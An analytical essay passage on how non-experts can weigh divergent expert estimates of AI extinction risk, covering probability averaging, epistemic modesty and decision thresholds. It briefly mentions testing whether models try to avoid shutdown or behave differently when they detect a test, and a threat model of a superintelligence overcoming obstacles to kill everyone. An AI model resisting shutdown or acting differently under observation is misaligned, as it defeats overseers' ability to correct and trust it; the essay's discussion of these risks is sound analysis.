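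Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means are misleading when the estimates behind them span several orders of magnitude. He puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, and concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where it is below 3 percent. But even if he is right that we probably live in a low-risk world, the overall risk can be much higher. If there is a 60 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent and a 40 percent chance that it is 50 percent, the overall risk is 20.6 percent. Someone who has to act before finding out which world this is should plan for the overall figure.

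Any kind of averaging can also understate what experts collectively know. Suppose two experts both start at 5 percent, and each finds separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Both will then estimate 14 percent, so any average of their estimates will also be 14 percent. But someone with both pieces of evidence should estimate 32 percent. Averages work best when experts have looked at the same evidence and judged it differently, which is probably true of much of the AI dispute but not all.

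### Should non-experts trust their own judgement?

The discussion so far has been about non-experts with no opinion of their own. But most people who follow this dispute have read some of the arguments and found one side more convincing. Philosophers disagree about how much weight these people should give their own opinion.

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that a non-expert's own judgment should count for almost nothing. Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have discussed one tree at length. Adam is 80 percent sure that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60 percent. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60 percent too, since Adam's view is no more likely to be right just because it is his own. If Adam then goes above 60 percent because the leaves look like oak leaves,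 he counts the leaves twice, since they are already the reason he said 80.

On this view, someone who thinks one argument refutes the experts should first ask whether the experts already know that argument, as they usually do. A critic who shows that the experts are biased must also show that he is less biased, or that he has some other advantage that makes up for knowing less.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, rejects this kind of modesty. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that deference should depend on how well an institution corrects its mistakes. He defers completely to the stock market on short-term prices, because anyone who spots an error can make money by correcting it and soon finds out whether they were right. But he was willing to believe that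 the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and no outsider could overrule them or profit from knowing better.

Soon afterwards the Bank of Japan began creating much more money, and real growth reached 2.3 percent. One country's growth after one change of policy is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky admits that he cherry-picked the example. He also says he once endorsed a badly mistaken theory of obesity and lost money by underestimating progress in AI. Bad incentives can explain why an institution might be wrong without showing that its critic is right. Nobel laureates had also criticised the bank, so he was choosing between experts more than defying them.

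Forecasts of extinction are much more like the Bank of Japan's policy than like share prices, because nobody could collect on a bet that everyone would die. By Yudkowsky's test, non-experts therefore have little reason to defer to most AI researchers, whether worried or calm. But they have no more reason to defer to MIRI, since nothing corrects its forecasts either.

Lewis's rule is to find the people best placed to answer the question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. He concedes that it can be hard to tell who these people are. In the early 1940s, most explosives experts would have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was impossible, while the physicists working on one would have disagreed. For extinction risk, the right people might be machine-learning researchers, safety specialists or superforecasters, and these groups give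 different answers.

Lewis suggests choosing between such groups by checking whether members of one come to agree with the other after the two have talked. This test gives no clear answer in this dispute. Some prominent builders, such as Yoshua Bengio, came to share the safety researchers' fears, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration did not.

His assumption that experts already know the main arguments is also doubtful here, because many AI researchers are unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. A non-expert who has studied it might therefore know something relevant that those researchers don't, though studying it doesn't persuade everyone.

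Few philosophers accept strong modesty, so by his own rule Lewis should defer to them and give it up. He sees this problem and makes an exception for the question of modesty itself.

His most practical suggestion is that people keep two figures, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one that allows for what others think. Suppose Adam says 80 percent, Beatrice moves from 40 to 60 out of respect for him, and Charlie says 40. The three stated figures average 60 percent, but their separate judgements average 53, because Beatrice's move means Adam's opinion is counted one and a half times. The AI Impacts surveys ask for only one figure, so some of the answers may partly reflect what researchers think other researchers believe.

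### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Some critics think non-experts should ignore these numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none works for extinction from AI. The first is to count similar cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, but nothing like this has happened before.

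A forecaster can also use a reliable theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can use records of thousands of small impacts to work out how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will control it.

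The only basis left for an estimate is personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons, they found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI accidentally wiping out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

They also argue that a good track record can't show whose judgement to trust about very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who is just as good except that he never gives an answer below 1 percent. The second could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Such events hardly affect an overall score, so by their calculation it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of telling the two apart with one common scoring rule,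 and about a trillion with another.

These enormous figures depend on the test's setup, in which the two forecasters got different questions, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. If both answered the same questions, all about events with less than a 1 percent chance, a rough calculation suggests that about a thousand questions would be enough under the first scoring rule. So skill at forecasting rare events can be measured in principle, though someone who was good at predicting rare storms or bank failures might still be bad at predicting extinction.

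Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such forecasts to restrict what people may do, though they don't mind companies or academics using them. Their reason is that a government owes its citizens a justification that reasonable people can accept. They are right that an unexplained number is not such a justification. A minister who banned a product because the risk was 10 percent would have no good answer if its maker asked why the figure was not 1 percent.

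Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a different objection. In a CNN report that Scripps News carried in September 2026, she said that scientific claims, unlike religious ones, have to be falsifiable: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them."

A probability of extinction does badly by this standard. If humanity is still here in 2036, that won't refute Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent. It also won't confirm that the risk was below 0.01 percent, so Khlaaf's objection applies equally to confident reassurance. Some of the claims behind the estimates are easier to test. For example, researchers can check whether models try to avoid being shut down or behave differently when they detect a test.

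Her complaint applies most clearly to one of Soares's answers. When the reporter asked how AI would kill everyone, he said the worry was an AI that could develop its own advanced technology from almost nothing. He can then answer any obstacle a critic mentions by saying that a superintelligence would find a way round it. This reply isn't absurd, since a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play. But the beginner can be sure because grandmasters have beaten thousands of beginners, and nobody has seen a superintelligence.

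Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told the same reporter that such "handwaving" was fine in casual conversation, but that laws need measurable evidence. He pointed out that laws and supply controls already prevent most chemical weapons attacks, although information about how to make the weapons is public. This is good evidence about human attackers, but weaker evidence about an AI system much more capable than they are.

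### Deciding without an agreed number

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to restrict AI, and doing nothing means permitting it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments should act, and they recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase the risk of extinction.

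One reader asked Narayanan and Kapoor how they could know that restrictions would increase the risk. It is hard to be confident of that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low, and companies may also be imposing a danger on people who never agreed to it. Narayanan and Kapoor do have a rough number in mind. They say Lina Khan's 15 percent is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which puts their own limit for optimism at around 0.015 percent.

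It may be easier to start from the decision. A researcher whose comments appear in the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of today's AI, argues that p(doom) matters only as it relates to specific decisions, so the first step is to work out what level of risk would change each one. Suppose a safety test costs $1 billion and would halve the risk of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The test is worth its price if the risk is above 0.2 percent. Four of the five invented experts' estimates are above that level, as are all three averages, so the decision is the same whether the true figure is 7 or 25 percent.

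A much more expensive measure, such as halting development for years, might be worthwhile only if the risk were above 20 percent. The arithmetic mean of 25.2 percent is above that threshold, while the median and the geometric mean are below it. One of Hanania's readers wrote that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction justify very similar policies, which is plausible for cheap precautions but not for expensive ones.

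A forecast also depends on what the forecaster assumes governments will do. Another of Hanania's readers suggested that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or seriously restrict dangerous AI. If so, their low numbers are no argument against restrictions. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid on course for the Earth, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but people would still need to deflect them.

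A non-expert should ask for two probabilities of extinction, one if a particular measure is adopted and one if it isn't. An expert who puts the risk at 10 percent either way has given no reason to adopt the measure. An expert who thinks it would reduce the risk from 1 percent to half a percent sounds far less alarmed, but has given a reason to adopt it.
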